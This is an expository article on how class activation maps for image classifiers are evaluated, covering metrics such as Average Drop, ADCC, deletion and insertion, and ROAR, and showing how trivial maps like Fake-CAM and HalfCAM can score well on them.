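# Evaluation metrics for class activation maps and whether higher scores mean better explanations

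## Class activation maps and what makes one a good explanation

A class activation map, or CAM, is a heatmap that shows which parts of an image led a classifier to a given class. If a network labels a photograph "dome", the map for that class is bright over the parts that raised the score for "dome" and dark elsewhere. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the technique, and researchers have since published dozens of variants. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers that create, refine or analyse such maps. CAMs are a type of saliency map, which scores each pixel or region of an input by its importance to the model's output.

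Engineers use these maps to find faults in a classifier, and users may check them before trusting a prediction. Researchers usually argue for a new variant by showing that it scores higher than earlier ones on a few automatic metrics. Whether a higher score means a better explanation depends on how the map is produced and what people want from it.

### From image to probability

Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Early filters respond to edges and textures, and later ones respond to more complex patterns, such as parts of objects. The grids usually shrink from layer to layer. In VGG-16, a network that many CAM papers use, the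 last convolutional layer turns a 224 × 224 pixel image into grids of 14 × 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels.

The final layers turn the feature maps into one raw number per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Writing S_c for the logit of class c, the probability is

p_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

where the sum runs over all classes. Three classes with logits 5, 3 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. Only the differences between logits matter here: adding 10 to all three leaves the probabilities as they were. Papers often call the probability the model's confidence.

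Zhou and colleagues worked with networks that end by averaging each feature map over all its positions (global average pooling), multiplying each average by a weight for class c, and adding up the results to get the logit. You get the same logit if you first multiply the feature maps by the class weights and add them up at each position, then average over positions. The grid of weighted sums is the class activation map, and its cells sum exactly to the logit, apart from a constant factor. For one image of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

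### Making the map

Later methods generalise this to

L_c = ReLU(Σ_k w_k^c A_k)

Here c is the target class, whose score the map is meant to explain. A_k is the k-th feature map of the chosen layer, and w_k^c is its weight for class c. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The original CAM had no ReLU. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) added it in *Grad-CAM* because they wanted only the features that raise the target class's score, and thought that negative cells probably belong to other classes.

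Two steps remain before the map is displayed. The first is upsampling, which stretches the small grid to the size of the image by interpolation and gives CAMs their soft, blob-like look. The second is scaling to the range from 0 to 1, where the choice of method can change the map's values. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) describes two common methods. One sets negative values to zero and divides by the maximum. The other, min-max scaling, subtracts the minimum and divides by the range. For a raw map with cells of −2, 0 and 4, the first method gives 0, 0 and 1, while min-max scaling gives 0, 0.33 and 1.

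Adding 2 to every cell in the raw maps of all classes raises all the logits by the same amount. Softmax cancels the change, so the classifier is mathematically the same. But the max recipe now gives the middle cell 0.33 instead of 0. Min-max scaling avoids this problem, but Kim and colleagues found no simple interpretation of the scaled values under either recipe. The best description they could offer was a feature value before softmax, relative to the largest one in the image. A value of 0.8 is therefore neither a probability nor a share of the decision. Brightness can't be compared across classes either, because every map reaches 1 somewhere, even the map for a class the model gives a probability of 0.2%.

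CAM methods differ mainly in how they choose the weights. The original CAM takes them from the network's last layer, which works only for networks that end in the way Zhou and colleagues required. Grad-CAM uses gradients. For each cell of a feature map, it computes how much the logit would change if the cell's value changed slightly, then averages the results over all cells to get that feature map's weight. This works for nearly any convolutional network, and it gives the same map as CAM on networks that meet Zhou and colleagues' requirement.

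Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) objected in *Grad-CAM++* that Grad-CAM's plain averaging of gradients favours patterns that cover a lot of space. In their invented example, three feature maps are active in 15, 4 and 2 cells of an 80-cell grid. Grad-CAM gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the two smaller patterns appear faint in the combined map. Grad-CAM++ instead takes a weighted average of the positive gradients, which makes all three equally strong in this example.

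Two other methods don't use gradients. In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared three feature maps for one image and showed that the map with the largest Grad-CAM weight raised the target score least when the network saw only the region that map highlighted. Score-CAM therefore bases the weights on this kind of test. It upsamples each feature map, scales it to 0–1, multiplies the image by it, runs the network on the result and bases the map's weight on the target class's score. In *Ablation-CAM*, Desai and Ramaswamy (2020) instead set one feature map at a time to zero and base its weight on how much the target score falls. Both methods need a separate run for every feature map, often hundreds per image. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, reports that Score-CAM takes over 32 hours on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, compared with 30 minutes for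 Grad-CAM.

The map also depends on which score the method starts from. For a picture of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, Cai found that Grad-CAM for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog when it started from the logit, but not when it started from the softmax probability. But starting from the probability failed on an image that the network labelled "axolotl" with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The gradients nearly vanished and the map missed the animal.

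### Four meanings of "better"

The same network and image can therefore yield many different maps, which need to be compared. People mean at least four things when they call one map the best.

A map can be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used to reach its output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, uses a strict version of this requirement, in which the map should identify all regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. A map can also be plausible, meaning that it matches what a person expects the model to use. It can be well placed, covering the object and little else. Finally, it can be useful, meaning that people do a task better with the map than without it.

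Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on all four, using different models and tasks, and the results show how separate the measurements are. To test faithfulness, they covered patches of each image, recorded how much the model's score changed, and compared those changes with the map. Grad-CAM's rank correlation was 0.254, higher than the original CAM's 0.208 but low for two accounts of the same model. To test something close to plausibility, they compared maps from a question-answering model with records of where people looked to answer the same questions, and found a correlation of 0.136. To test placement, they compared boxes drawn from the maps with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. To test use, they examined a classifier that told doctors from nurses. The maps helped by showing that it was wrongly relying on faces and hairstyles, because most of the doctors in the training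 images were men and nearly all the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives an imagined case in which the four diverge. A network is trained to detect tumours in X-ray images, but every training image with a tumour also has a small printed cross at the bottom, so the network learns to detect the cross. A faithful map for "tumour" is therefore bright on the cross and dark on the tumour. A doctor will probably call this a bad map because it is implausible and, judged against the tumour's outline, badly placed. But the map is correct, and an engineer needs it to find the fault.

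A second map for the same network that highlighted the tumour would be false, even though the doctor would approve of it and it would overlap well with the tumour's outline. A hospital that trusted this map might discover that the network relies on the cross only when images without one arrived.

*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) gives an everyday example of the second map, which highlights the cat when the model actually relied on the litter box. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws the same distinction between plausibility and faithfulness for language software, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

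Some experimental evidence supports treating plausibility and faithfulness as independent. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined classifiers trained on data with controlled shortcuts, along with several training methods meant to steer a model towards the right evidence. Some of the methods improved plausibility more consistently than faithfulness. Another could make models more robust to a change in the shortcut while making their explanations less faithful. A faithful map also doesn't mean that the model is sound, because the map may show that the model relies on the wrong evidence, as in the X-ray case.

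Placement is perhaps the easiest of the four to mistake for faithfulness, because CAMs began partly as a way to locate objects without training on boxes. Kim and colleagues point out that locating an object and explaining a decision require different maps. A map that locates a bird should cover the whole bird, but a map of what separates two species that differ only in the head and wing should highlight those parts. In the Grad-CAM++ paper, Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn that overlap with a box need not correspond to the factors behind the network's decision, but they also present fuller coverage of the object as an advantage of their method. Cai names Grad-CAM++ among several methods whose ability to locate an object is confused with an ability to explain a decision. His test case is a picture of a dog and a cat with "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, as the target class. A good map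 for the orchid should not highlight either animal.

### Why there is no answer key

Nobody has the correct map for a real photograph, so we can't find the most faithful map by comparing each one with it. A person can outline a bird, but the outline only shows where the bird is. Many bird species are photographed mainly against one kind of background, such as trees, and a network trained on those photographs may use the trees to identify the bird. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that the right explanation depends on the trained model, and that nobody knows the model's shortcuts in advance.

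Assigning credit to individual pixels takes assumptions, even though anyone can inspect every number inside the network and run it on any image. For the networks of Zhou and colleagues, the map even adds up to the logit, but that sum divides the credit among cells of the last layer, and each cell's value depends on a patch of the image much larger than the block of pixels under it.

"What the model used" has no single definition. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) says an ideal map should contain the minimum set of pixels relevant to the output, whereas the breast MRI study says it should contain all influential regions. If a photograph shows two dogs, either of which would be enough for the label "dog", the minimum set contains only one dog, while a full account of the evidence contains both. Covering either dog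 alone to test its influence may hardly change the model's score for "dog", which would suggest that neither dog matters.

A map can also be used to answer different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?", which can have different correct answers for the same network and image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of 105 works that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually depends on which assumptions one prefers. Such conflicts are common; in a comparison they cite of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

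Some maps are still better than others. In the X-ray example, a map that ignores the cross is wrong under any sensible definition. But on ordinary photographs researchers cannot check a map directly, so they use indirect metrics, most of which fall into three families. The first measures how the model's confidence in the target class changes when it is given only the highlighted part of the image. The second measures how that confidence changes as pixels are added or removed in the map's order of importance. The third compares the map with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object.

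## Scores from showing the model only the highlighted image

A common way to score a CAM is to multiply the image by the map, pixel by pixel, and run the classifier on the result. Pixels with a map value of 1 keep their brightness, those with a value of 0 turn black, and the rest darken in proportion. If the masked image retains the information needed to identify the target class, the model's confidence in that class should stay high. Chattopadhyay and colleagues built two metrics on this idea in the Grad-CAM++ paper, and researchers have since used them in many papers to argue for new methods.

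### Drop, increase and gain

Write Y_i for the model's confidence in the target class on the full version of image i, O_i for its confidence on the masked version, and N for the number of images. Then

Average Drop = (100 / N) Σ_i max(0, Y_i − O_i) / Y_i

and lower values count as better. Each fall is relative to the full-image confidence, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.45 and a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 both count as 50%. Rises count as zero, which stops a rise on one image from cancelling a fall on another.

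Increase in Confidence, which many papers call Average Increase, is the percentage of images for which O_i is greater than Y_i. Higher is better. *Shap-CAM* (2022) explains that the context in some images is distracting, so the model should become more confident when it sees only the highlighted region.

Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, added a metric that also takes the size of the rises into account:

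Average Gain = (100 / N) Σ_i max(0, O_i − Y_i) / (1 − Y_i)

The denominator is the most that the confidence could have risen. Three images show how the metrics differ:

| | Full image | Masked image | Drop | Increase | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 50% | no | 0% |
| Image 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0% | no | 0% |
| Image 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0% | yes | 40% |
| All three | | | 16.7% | 33.3% | 13.3% |

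On image 3 the confidence rose by 0.2 out of a possible 0.5, which gives the gain of 40%.

The formula for Average Drop in Domeniconi and colleagues' paper divides by the masked confidence O_i. With that denominator, the drop on image 1 would be 100%, and a fall from 0.9 to 0.1 would be a drop of 800%. This is probably a misprint, because the paper later subtracts the drop from 1 to build a composite score, which only works if the drop can't exceed 1.

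Papers also use the same metric names for different tests. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) keeps only the 15% of pixels that the map scores highest. *Shap-CAM* limits the number of positive pixels before masking. *JAFAR* (Couairon, Chambon and colleagues, 2025) keeps every pixel with a positive score at full brightness and blacks out the others, so a pixel scored 0.01 is as visible as one scored 1.

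An Average Drop score copied from one paper into another paper's comparison means little, because results can differ even when the network and images are nominally the same. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and ImageNet's validation photographs, Poppi and colleagues report an Average Drop of 66.42, while Zhang and colleagues report 14.2. Score-CAM beats Grad-CAM by 40 points in the first paper and by 0.7 in the second. But for Score-CAM on ResNet-50, another common network, the two papers report nearly identical scores of 8.61 and 8.6.

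### A map that shows everything

In 2021 Poppi and colleagues showed that a useless map can get nearly perfect scores. Their Fake-CAM is 1 everywhere except for the top-left pixel, which is 0 because min-max scaling a constant map would require dividing by zero. Fake-CAM contains no information about the model or the class. Multiplying an image by it leaves the image practically unchanged, so the model's confidence hardly changes.

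Across all 50,000 validation photographs, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.15 with VGG-16 and 0.38 with ResNet-50. Score-CAM, the best of the real methods, had 26.13 and 8.61.

Fake-CAM also did well on Increase in Confidence, with 45.51% on VGG-16 against 24.75% for Score-CAM. A score near one half is expected, because blackening one pixel raises or lowers the confidence by a tiny amount and any rise counts as a success, so each image is roughly a coin toss. Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on both metrics for all six networks they tested, but in their results Score-CAM had the higher Increase in Confidence on ResNet-101 (47.93% against 43.98%) and ResNeXt-101 (47.70% against 42.43%). These two exceptions do little to support the metric, because Score-CAM led by only about four or five points over a map that hides a single pixel.

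Average Drop is limited because it only tests whether the visible part of the image is enough for the prediction. The formula has no term for how much of the image is visible. Domeniconi and colleagues explain that adding an irrelevant region to a map is unlikely to lower the class probability, because it reveals more of the original image.

Suppose a model recognises woodpeckers by the head alone, and gives one photograph a confidence of 0.9. A map that shows only the head might lower this to 0.72, a drop of 20%, because no training image showed a head surrounded by black. A second map that adds the body and the tree trunk might give 0.88, a drop of about 2%. The second map gets the better score even though it highlights two things that the model doesn't use. A third map that shows the whole photograph has a drop of zero, the best possible score.

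To measure how much confidence a model can lose while the object stays visible, Zhang and colleagues used the hand-drawn box around the object as the map and blacked out everything outside it. On VGG-16, this gave an Average Drop of 67.2. Some of that loss may come from removing real evidence, since models do use an object's surroundings, and some may come from the unnatural black area. Average Drop cannot separate the two effects, and a map can reduce both by showing more of the image.

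Revealing more of the image can lower the model's confidence in the target class if the new region contains evidence for another class. In principle, Increase in Confidence, also called Average Increase, covers this case. *CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models* (2024) says that Average Drop shows whether the map hid relevant information, while Average Increase shows whether it removed unnecessary information. But a map that removes nothing can still score about 45% on Average Increase, as Fake-CAM did.

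The same paper uses these metrics because they "align with human interpretation" and favour maps with contiguous regions. Those reasons suggest that high-scoring maps will look plausible and tidy, but not that they will be faithful.

### Three partial repairs

One way to prevent a map from scoring higher just by highlighting more of the image is to make every map show the same amount. *Integrated Grad-CAM* does this by keeping exactly 15% of the pixels. But the model's evidence may cover 5% of one photograph and 40% of another, so the rule would include irrelevant pixels in the first and hide relevant ones in the second.

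Zhang and colleagues call the weakness of the older metrics a "fundamental flaw" and propose Average Gain, which gives no credit for merely preserving the model's confidence. Fake-CAM leaves the image almost unchanged, so its Average Gain is only 1.6 on ResNet-50 and 0.6 on VGG-16, compared with 17.6 and 14.7 for Grad-CAM. In the same experiment, Fake-CAM's Increase in Confidence was 46.0% and 42.6%, slightly higher than Grad-CAM's on both networks.

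The separation is much weaker on vision transformers, a type of network that splits the image into patches and relates them to each other. On the transformer ViT-B, Fake-CAM's gain of 0.4 equalled that of XGrad-CAM, a real method, and was higher than the 0.2 of Layer-CAM, another real method. Average Gain also does not count falls in confidence. A method could raise confidence sharply on half of the images, reduce it to almost nothing on the other half, and still have an excellent gain. Average Gain therefore has to be reported with Average Drop, and neither metric accounts for the size of the highlighted area.

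*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the two older metrics, Average Drop and Average Increase, citing the flaw. It doesn't use Average Gain either, and relies on metrics from the other two families.

Poppi and colleagues proposed the third repair, ADCC, in the same paper as Fake-CAM. They wanted a single score that would penalise a map for showing too much, because they found comparisons across several metrics cumbersome. ADCC combines three parts.

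**Coherency** is the Pearson correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, between a map of the original image and a new map computed after masking the image with the first one. A map that contains all the relevant features should stay the same when only those features remain.

**Complexity** measures how much of the image the map highlights. It is defined as the sum of the map's absolute values, but the published percentages correspond to the average value per pixel. By that average, a map of ones has a complexity of 1, and a map that is 1 on a fifth of the image and 0 elsewhere has a complexity of 0.2.

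Average Drop is the remaining part, as a fraction instead of a percentage. ADCC is the harmonic mean of the three after flipping the two for which lower is better:

ADCC = 3 / [1 / Coherency + 1 / (1 − Complexity) + 1 / (1 − Average Drop)]

A harmonic mean is close to zero whenever any one of its parts is close to zero, so two excellent parts can't make up for a terrible one. On VGG-16 the results, in percent, were:

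| Method | Average Drop | Coherency | Complexity | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 69.20 | 15.65 | 53.52 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 89.34 | 26.33 | 75.65 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 93.83 | 20.27 | 81.66 |

Fake-CAM's result is easy to reproduce. Its map has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, one of which is 0, so 1 − Complexity is 1/50,176. The formula then gives about 3/50,178, or 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%.

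### What ADCC trades against what

ADCC prevents Fake-CAM from scoring well, but its rankings depend on how it weighs lost confidence against map size. On ResNeXt-50, Score-CAM had an Average Drop of 7.20 and a complexity of 46.86, while Grad-CAM had 28.06 and 25.57. Score-CAM kept far more of the confidence and was more coherent, but Grad-CAM highlighted much less of the image and had a slightly higher ADCC, at 76.09 against 75.38. Poppi and colleagues weight Average Drop, coherency and complexity equally. This is simple, but nothing about the network justifies it, and some other weightings would rank Score-CAM higher.

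A method can rank first on one metric and near the bottom on another. Couairon and colleagues developed JAFAR, which enlarges a network's small feature maps using the full-size image as a guide, so that class activation maps built from them look sharper. They compared it with nine other ways of enlarging the features, using Grad-CAM on 2,000 images that a vision transformer had classified correctly. Of the ten methods, SAPA had the best Average Drop (8.5) and the best Average Increase (32.7%), but it came ninth on ADCC with 55.4 because its complexity was high, at 69.6. JAFAR came first on ADCC with 73.3, although its Average Drop was worse than SAPA's, at 17.4.

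Couairon and colleagues conclude that JAFAR's maps are significantly more faithful. Whether that holds against SAPA depends on how one weighs the area shown against the confidence kept. The comparison with ordinary bilinear interpolation is more convincing, because JAFAR had both a lower Average Drop (17.4 versus 19.0) and lower complexity (44.1 versus 59.9). It kept more confidence while showing less of the image, so it did better on this test however the two are weighted. A single composite score does not show whether a method improved on both measures or improved on one at the expense of the other.

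The complexity term also unfairly penalizes some correct maps. If the model's evidence fills half the image, a correct map with perfect coherency and no drop has an ADCC of 3 / (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75. If the evidence fills a tenth of the image, an equally good map gets 3 / (1 + 1.11 + 1) = 0.96. The score therefore depends partly on how much of the image the evidence fills, and a method may score higher by trimming a correct map.

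A method can also score 100% on coherency by ignoring the image altogether, as Fake-CAM did. Poppi and colleagues note that coherency is highest when the method doesn't respond to changes in the input image, which they mean as a virtue. A map that always highlighted the tumour in the X-ray example would also be coherent, although the model relied on the printed cross, because coherency measures only whether a method is consistent with itself.

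### HalfCAM

A trivial map that ignores the image therefore gets the maximum coherency score. To get a good ADCC, it only needs low complexity and a small drop in the model's confidence, which it can achieve by dimming the image instead of hiding parts of it.

Domeniconi and colleagues tested such a map in 2026. Their HalfCAM is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1, which prevent min-max scaling to the range from 0 to 1 from changing the other values. The masked image is the same picture at half strength, and a network can often still recognise it.

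Suppose that this costs 10% of the confidence. Coherency is 1, because HalfCAM comes out the same for every image. Complexity is almost exactly 0.5. So

ADCC = 3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9) = 3 / 4.111 ≈ 0.73

A score of 0.73 would beat Grad-CAM's 0.54 on VGG-16 and come close to Grad-CAM++'s 0.76. It is also nearly the 0.75 that a perfect map gets when the evidence fills half the frame. A darker version could score higher. If a uniform value of 0.3 caused a drop of 20%, the score would be 3 / (1 + 1.43 + 1.25), or about 0.82, the same as Score-CAM's result on VGG-16.

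Domeniconi and colleagues ran HalfCAM on 1,000 random ImageNet images with two older convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and VGG-11) and two more recent networks (Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny). They also tested a map of random values and a map of ones with a single zero. HalfCAM's scores were comparable to those of real CAM methods on both Average Drop and ADCC. In response, the researchers proposed ARCC, a composite metric that replaces Average Drop with a score based on removing pixels in order of importance. ARCC gave all three trivial maps low scores.

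Couairon and colleagues compute complexity by counting the pixels above zero instead of averaging their values. HalfCAM has only one pixel at zero, so its complexity under this rule is nearly 1 and its ADCC drops sharply, as Fake-CAM's does. The drawback is that a faintly highlighted background pixel counts as much as a bright pixel on the object. Two papers can therefore both report "ADCC" but use different definitions, and only the one that counts pixels would give HalfCAM a low score.

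HalfCAM shows that an ADCC of 0.73 is not evidence that a map contains any information about the model, though it doesn't prove that the real methods with similar scores are bad. Cai nevertheless prints an ADCC score beside each heatmap in his 2025 comparison of CAM methods and tells readers that higher scores indicate better performance.

### Should a map raise the model's confidence?

Increase in Confidence and Average Gain scores improve when the model's confidence rises, but a rise isn't necessarily a good sign, because the target's probability also depends on the evidence for other classes.

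In the earlier softmax example, the logits were 5, 3 and 0, and the target class had a probability of 0.876. Suppose the evidence for the second class lies in one corner of the image and a map hides that corner, so the second logit falls from 3 to 0. The target's logit is still 5, but its probability rises to 0.987. This counts as a success under Increase in Confidence, and the gain for this image is 89%, even though the highlighted image contains no more evidence for the target than the full image did.

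Whether this makes it a good map depends on what it should explain. A map of what supports the target class should leave out the corner, which is irrelevant to that question. But the corner is why the model was 87.6% confident and not 98.7%, so a map that leaves it out can't explain the lower confidence.

*Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* (2026) argues for explaining the model's actual confidence. It criticizes most methods for looking for regions that raise the score and overlooking those that lower it. Its alternative, the Metropolis-Hastings Explainer, looks for masked images that keep the model's confidence close to its original value.

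The explainer builds its map from a series of masks, without using feature maps or gradients. It starts with a random mask and repeatedly proposes a changed version. For each proposal, it runs the model on the masked image and measures how far the output is from the output on the full image. It rejects any proposal whose distance exceeds a cutoff, which is 0.1 by default. Otherwise, a proposal is more likely to replace the current mask if the distance is small and, other things being equal, if the mask is smaller. After up to 4,000 proposals, the explainer adds up the accepted masks to produce the map, giving more weight to masks for which the model had higher confidence in the target class.

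To evaluate such maps, the paper reports the absolute difference between the masked and the original confidence, which it calls "dis". Lower is better. In the three-image example, the differences are 0.45, 0 and 0.2, for an average of 0.217. Image 3 has an error of 0.2 because its confidence rose from 0.5 to 0.7. The same rise gets a perfect score under Average Drop and improves the score under Average Gain.

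In the experiments in *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score*, two changes to the method improved its scores on the conventional metrics, Average Drop and Average Increase, but made it reproduce the model's original confidence less well. The first change, a variant called MHE-e, runs the same kind of search but favours masks that give high confidence instead of masks that match the original confidence. On photographs of birds, with ResNet-50, MHE-e raised the confidence on 66.4% of images (Average Increase), compared with 52.2% for the standard version, and its Average Drop was lower, at 9.9% against 13.8%. But its average distance from the original confidence was 0.225, compared with 0.134. The second change, loosening the cutoff in the standard version, also improved both metrics while increasing the distance.

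If the model's confidence on the masked image stays close to its confidence on the original, it will be slightly higher about half the time. This explains why the standard version's 52.2% is close to one half, and the same reasoning applies to Fake-CAM. Increase in Confidence is therefore a poor test for any map designed to match the model's output.

Matching the confidence also has drawbacks. Many combinations of supporting and opposing regions can produce the same probability, so a match doesn't show that the map shows the right one. The finished map also has only one scale of importance. The paper acknowledges that some regions that lower the score may get values similar to those that raise it, so a viewer may not be able to tell whether a bright patch counted for or against the class. It adds that the opposing regions need not be meaningful to a person, because the model may be responding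 to texture. The search is also slow, taking about 62 seconds per image on the paper's hardware, compared with 0.1 seconds for Grad-CAM.

The new metric also has the loophole that Poppi and colleagues found in Average Drop. The explainer favors small masks when it makes maps, but the distance used to score them has no term for area. A map that shows the entire image reproduces the original confidence exactly, so Fake-CAM would get a nearly perfect score.

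## Scores from adding or removing pixels in order of importance

A map can lower its Average Drop by showing more of the image. Deletion and insertion prevent this by using the map only to rank the pixels. Each step hides or reveals the same number of pixels for every map, so only their order differs.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion metric removes pixels in order of map value, from highest to lowest. It replaces the top few per cent with a fill, such as black, runs the classifier on the result and records its confidence in the target class. It repeats this with larger fractions until none of the original image remains. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the fraction removed. If the pixels that the model relies on have the highest map values, the confidence falls early and the area is small, so a lower score is better.

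| Fraction removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The area between two neighbouring points is the width of the step times the average of the two confidences. Here the four areas are 0.175, 0.0875, 0.0375 and 0.0125, which add up to a deletion score of 0.3125. If another map for the same image gave confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, its score would be 0.5125, which is worse.

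Insertion reverses this process, starting with an image made entirely of fill and restoring the original pixels, highest-ranked first. A higher score is better, because confidence should rise quickly if the map is good. Confidences of 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 give an insertion score of 0.675.

Restoring the top 30% of the pixels produces the same image as removing the bottom 70%, so *READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video classifiers, does not report removing the least relevant pixels first as a separate result. Many papers subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get a single number. *POLY-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) does this for a CAM method that combines several layers.

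Insertion tests whether the top-ranked pixels are enough for the prediction, and deletion tests whether they are necessary, so the two metrics can favour different maps. In the earlier photograph of two dogs, a map that ranks every pixel of the left dog first scores well on insertion but badly on deletion, because either dog alone keeps the confidence high. Englebert and colleagues conclude that a group of pixels differs in importance depending on whether it is added or removed, and that a single map can't properly show both kinds of importance.

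The settings also vary between papers. Englebert and colleagues change 224 pixels at a time over 224 steps, whereas *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses 100 steps. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) stop after removing 15% of the pixels and record the logit instead of the probability. Deletion scores from two papers are comparable only if these settings match.

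### Lost evidence or a damaged image

A fall in confidence supports a map only if the removed pixels caused it by taking evidence away. But a photograph with blacked-out patches is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the images in the training data. The network may lose confidence because of the patches' sharp edges and flat colour, regardless of what they cover.

A fill can also add evidence for a class. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, gave a ResNet50V2 network images containing only fill. For several common fills, the network predicted particular classes with high confidence.

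Gevaert and colleagues describe the drawbacks of three popular ways to replace removed pixels. Using the dataset's average colour hardly changes pixels that were already close to it. Random noise destroys more of the content, but adds fine-grained patterns that photographs lack. Blur avoids those patterns, but may leave the evidence visible. Englebert and colleagues use blur because it creates no artificial edges, but acknowledge that it doesn't fully solve the problem.

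### ROAR: retraining after removal

One response is to retrain the network on images with pixels removed. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this method as ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The evaluator computes a map for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked pixels in each image, for example the top 10%, with a constant value. The evaluator then trains a new network on the altered training images, measures its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeats the process for larger fractions. A map scores better when accuracy is lower. Since the new network was trained on images containing the fill, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels held information about the class that the rest of the image lacks.

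ROAR worked as intended on artificial data where the researchers knew which features were informative. Accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and removal reached the first informative one.

The obvious drawback is computing time. The 2018 paper trains five networks for every method and every fraction removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five fractions with three runs per combination, or 120 training runs. That was too many for ImageNet, so the comparison used CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 × 32 pixels.

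Gevaert and colleagues leave ROAR out of their benchmark because of a more basic objection. The retrained network can use different parts of the image from the original network, so ROAR measures which pixels are informative in the data, while the map was meant to explain the original network. In the X-ray example, a correct map ranks the printed cross first, so ROAR removes it. The new network can then learn to detect the tumours, in which case its accuracy stays high and the correct map gets a poor score.

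The same thing may explain a result in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), which tested Integrated Gradients and other methods on CIFAR-10. Integrated Gradients scores single pixels by adding up gradients on a path from a blank image to the real one. Removing the 70% of pixels it ranked highest did not reduce the retrained network's accuracy. The original network may still have relied on many of those pixels, since a new network can learn to classify small pictures from the scattered 30% that remain.

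ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed regions. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two maps that contained no information about the network, using CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. One map removed random single pixels, and the other removed a random rectangle with the same total area.

| Fraction removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
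|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random pixels | 76% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
| Accuracy, random rectangle | 66% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

The rectangle is a far better explanation by ROAR's standard, probably because a missing pixel's neighbours contain nearly the same information, whereas a rectangle can cover the whole bird.

Song and colleagues then smoothed maps from real methods, which makes the removed regions more block-like. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels, a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring uses only the map itself, so by the data processing inequality it can't add information about the network.

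They also construct a case in which the ROAR score improves even though the maps lose all their information about the model. Each image has two pixels, and its label is the value of the first. The original maps rank either the first or the second pixel highest, depending on what happens inside the model. If every map is changed to rank the first pixel highest, the maps become identical and no longer depend on the model. ROAR then always removes the pixel that determines the label, so the score improves.

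The blurring experiment is limited evidence against ROAR, because some of the improvement may reflect a better ranking. Averaging can make a noisy map's ranking more accurate, just as the mean of several thermometer readings is more accurate than one. This defence doesn't apply to the random rectangles. For Grad-CAM the effect of blurring was inconclusive, which Song and colleagues attribute to the low resolution of its maps. ROAR's bias towards smooth maps is therefore probably most serious when a paper compares CAMs with methods that score single pixels.

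### ROAD: a fill that is hard to detect

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analysed a further drawback of retraining in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. The new network can learn from the outline of the holes left by the removed pixels. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map ranks the object's pixels first, so removing them leaves a hole on the object's side. The retrained network only has to find the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

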